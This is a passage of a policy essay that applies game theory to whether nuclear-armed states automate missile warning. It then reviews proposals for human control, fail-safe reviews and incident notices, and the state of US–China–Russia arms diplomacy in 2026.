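If p is the probability that the other state holds back, holding back has the higher expected payoff when 1 + 3p is greater than 2 + p, which means when p is above 50 per cent. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, in which both states hold back or both automate, because each state does best by matching what it expects the other to do. Two governments that both prefer caution could still end up with automated warning because neither trusted the other.

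If the first state has secure submarines, a faster rival threatens it less, so its payoff for holding back alone rises from 1 to 1.8. Its expected payoff from holding back becomes 1.8 + 2.2p, and the threshold falls to about 17 per cent. If the payoff for holding back alone rose above 2, the state would do better to hold back whatever its rival did.

Doubts about the technology lower the threshold too. Suppose a government with the original payoffs decides that its automated system would be more accident-prone than it had assumed, and subtracts half a point from both payoffs for automating. It should then hold back if p is above 25 per cent. If it subtracts slightly more than a full point, it should hold back whatever its rival does. Poor training data, opacity and automation bias can therefore keep a government cautious even when it does not trust the other side at all.

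The prospects for restraint would be much worse if automating alone were worth more than 4. With a payoff of 5, for example, automating would be better at every value of p, and the two states would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by automating although both would be better off if neither did. This probably describes tracking better than warning. Automated warning gives a state little advantage over a rival that has no plan to attack, but a state that could find all its rival's submarines would gain a great deal of power over that rival. Lieber and Press expect the United States to keep improving its sensors and precision weapons in any case, because its conventional forces depend on them. Agreements are therefore more likely to preserve caution about warning than to stop tracking.

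Real governments face more than two choices and often more than one rival. A government may automate some tasks while refusing to automate others, and China has to consider India and Russia as well as the United States. The payoffs also depend on what leaders believe, which outsiders can only guess.

### Why restraint is hard to show

In the basic game, the outcome depends on whether each side believes the other is holding back. Governments could check many earlier nuclear promises by satellite, but satellites that can photograph silos, submarines under construction and missile tests cannot photograph software. Lin argues that even inspectors inside a command centre would learn little without seeing the code running on the computers, and that a determined cheat could easily disguise what the code was for. He concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally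 unverifiable". FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* similarly warns that countries may have no way to verify that others are keeping humans in control.

A state would also put itself at risk by opening its warning system to inspectors, because anyone who learned how the system classified missiles would know more about how to fool it. If a government refused an inspection, its rival therefore could not tell whether it was cheating or was honest and protecting itself.

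A state's promise to hold back does little on its own to change a rival's estimate of whether it is doing so. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival is holding back, and will hold back itself only if that chance is above 50 per cent. Because promises are easy to make, a restrained rival would make one 95 per cent of the time and an automating rival 85 per cent. Under Bayes' rule, hearing the promise raises the government's estimate only to 43 per cent.

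Suppose a rival invites foreign experts to an exercise in which its officers have to catch a planted software error. If a restrained rival would do this 60 per cent of the time and an automating one 20 per cent, the invitation raises the estimated probability that the rival is restrained from 40 to 67 per cent. These invented numbers illustrate that evidence of restraint is useful only if a state that had automated would find it difficult or damaging to provide.

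Lin thinks restraint is useful even without verification. A government can limit the risks of its own software without an agreement, and it benefits from fewer accidents whether or not its rival believes it has done so.

### Definitions, reviews and notices

Governments could start by agreeing on what human control means. According to Kimball, Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, and the United States repeated its promise to keep a human in the loop. These statements sound compatible, but neither specifies what an officer must do before passing on a warning. A more useful definition would name the task, for example by requiring two officers to examine the sensor data before they see a model's output.

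Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states discuss human control function by function, separately from the wider debate on autonomous weapons. They also report an objection from officials of states without nuclear weapons, who fear that praising human control could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. A shared definition of human control would clarify what counted as cheating, though it would not make cheating easier to detect.

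Kimball proposes "firebreaks", safeguards that would stop a computer's action from leading to nuclear use without human approval. He would keep early-warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch systems. Inspectors could check for a physical connection more easily than they could interpret a neural network, though they might miss a hidden link. Separation would prevent a model from launching missiles itself, but a president could still act on its false warning.

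A state can conduct a fail-safe review without an agreement with a rival. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) defines these as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews to make nuclear systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Su and colleagues mention an American review in 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants all nuclear-armed states to hold reviews that cover AI, because earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, that engineers could test them adequately and that human judgement remained central. It also wants reviewers to examine intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations as well as nuclear command.

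Of the proposals, these reviews would probably do the most to prevent accidents, but they would do less to reassure a rival, since a government would classify the findings. It could still publish the reviews' scope and the reviewers' names. Allies could also share methods for assessing AI, as Su and colleagues suggest.

Incident notices would address a different risk, that one side mistakes the other's accident for an attack. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. It would give governments a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning, so that a drone's collision or wrong turn would be less likely to start a fight. Su and colleagues also suggest hotlines for AI incidents, which they think could be particularly relevant for India and Pakistan.

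This approach has an advantage over limits on software because each side can see how the other's ships and drones behave. It would help less with early warning. A government might be reluctant to tell a rival that its warning system had just failed, and the message would have to reach the right officers within minutes. In 1995, Norway gave notice of a rocket launch weeks in advance, and the notice still did not reach the right officers.

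Kimball goes further and wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of experts on how they use AI in nuclear command. In Arms Control Today, he also calls for independent audits. Audits could provide much better evidence than a promise, but they would require the access that governments have most reason to refuse.

### Prospects in 2026

These proposals came in a bad year for nuclear diplomacy. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February without a successor. American officials met Russian and Chinese teams in Geneva that month, but China's ambassador said it was not "fair, reasonable or realistic" to expect his country to join three-way talks. According to Arab News' *US meeting Russia, China teams in Geneva on nuclear issue*, a senior American official wanted to bring the discussion to the five permanent members of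 the UN Security Council, which include Britain and France.

Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) reports that President Trump raised a three-way limit on warheads with Xi in May and said he had received a "very positive response". Later that month, the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Kimball says the five nuclear powers in the treaty had removed every passage that would have committed them to disarmament negotiations. States still could not agree on the final draft, which called only for "constructive dialogue".

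Talks on AI have made slightly more progress. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported a new line of communication. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes a more modest result, an agreement to continue a dialogue and discuss a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents. China's account, quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), also refers to continuing a dialogue, and to jointly preventing the misuse of AI.

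The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with advanced AI, which "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). This is broader than the Biden–Xi statement of 2024 because it also covers conventional operations. But neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). As Bessent described it, the understanding would also let AI judge a missile warning, as long as a person made the decision that followed.

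Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, sees AI as one of the more promising areas for reducing nuclear risk and considers the usual objections overstated. It argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly, even though the technology changes quickly, so an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years. Companies have also published many of their standards and testing practices, which negotiators could cite without revealing military secrets. The argument about slow adoption is fairly convincing for attack warning, where the American armed forces take years to replace software. It is weaker for intelligence, where the Pentagon is adopting AI much faster.

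An arrangement for the United States and China to notify each other of incidents seems the most likely next step, because both governments are already discussing one and neither would have to reveal how its warning system works. Limits on software are much less likely. Limits on launchers would be easier to check, and Kimball proposes that all five powers freeze theirs at current numbers. By his count, Russia and the United States have fewer than 800 each, China has about 550 including empty silos, and Britain and France have 96 between them. A freeze would avoid the danger that Lieber and Press see in further cuts, and much of it could be checked by satellite. But China would have to accept a permanently smaller force than Russia or the United States, and still trust that they were not learning to find its missiles.
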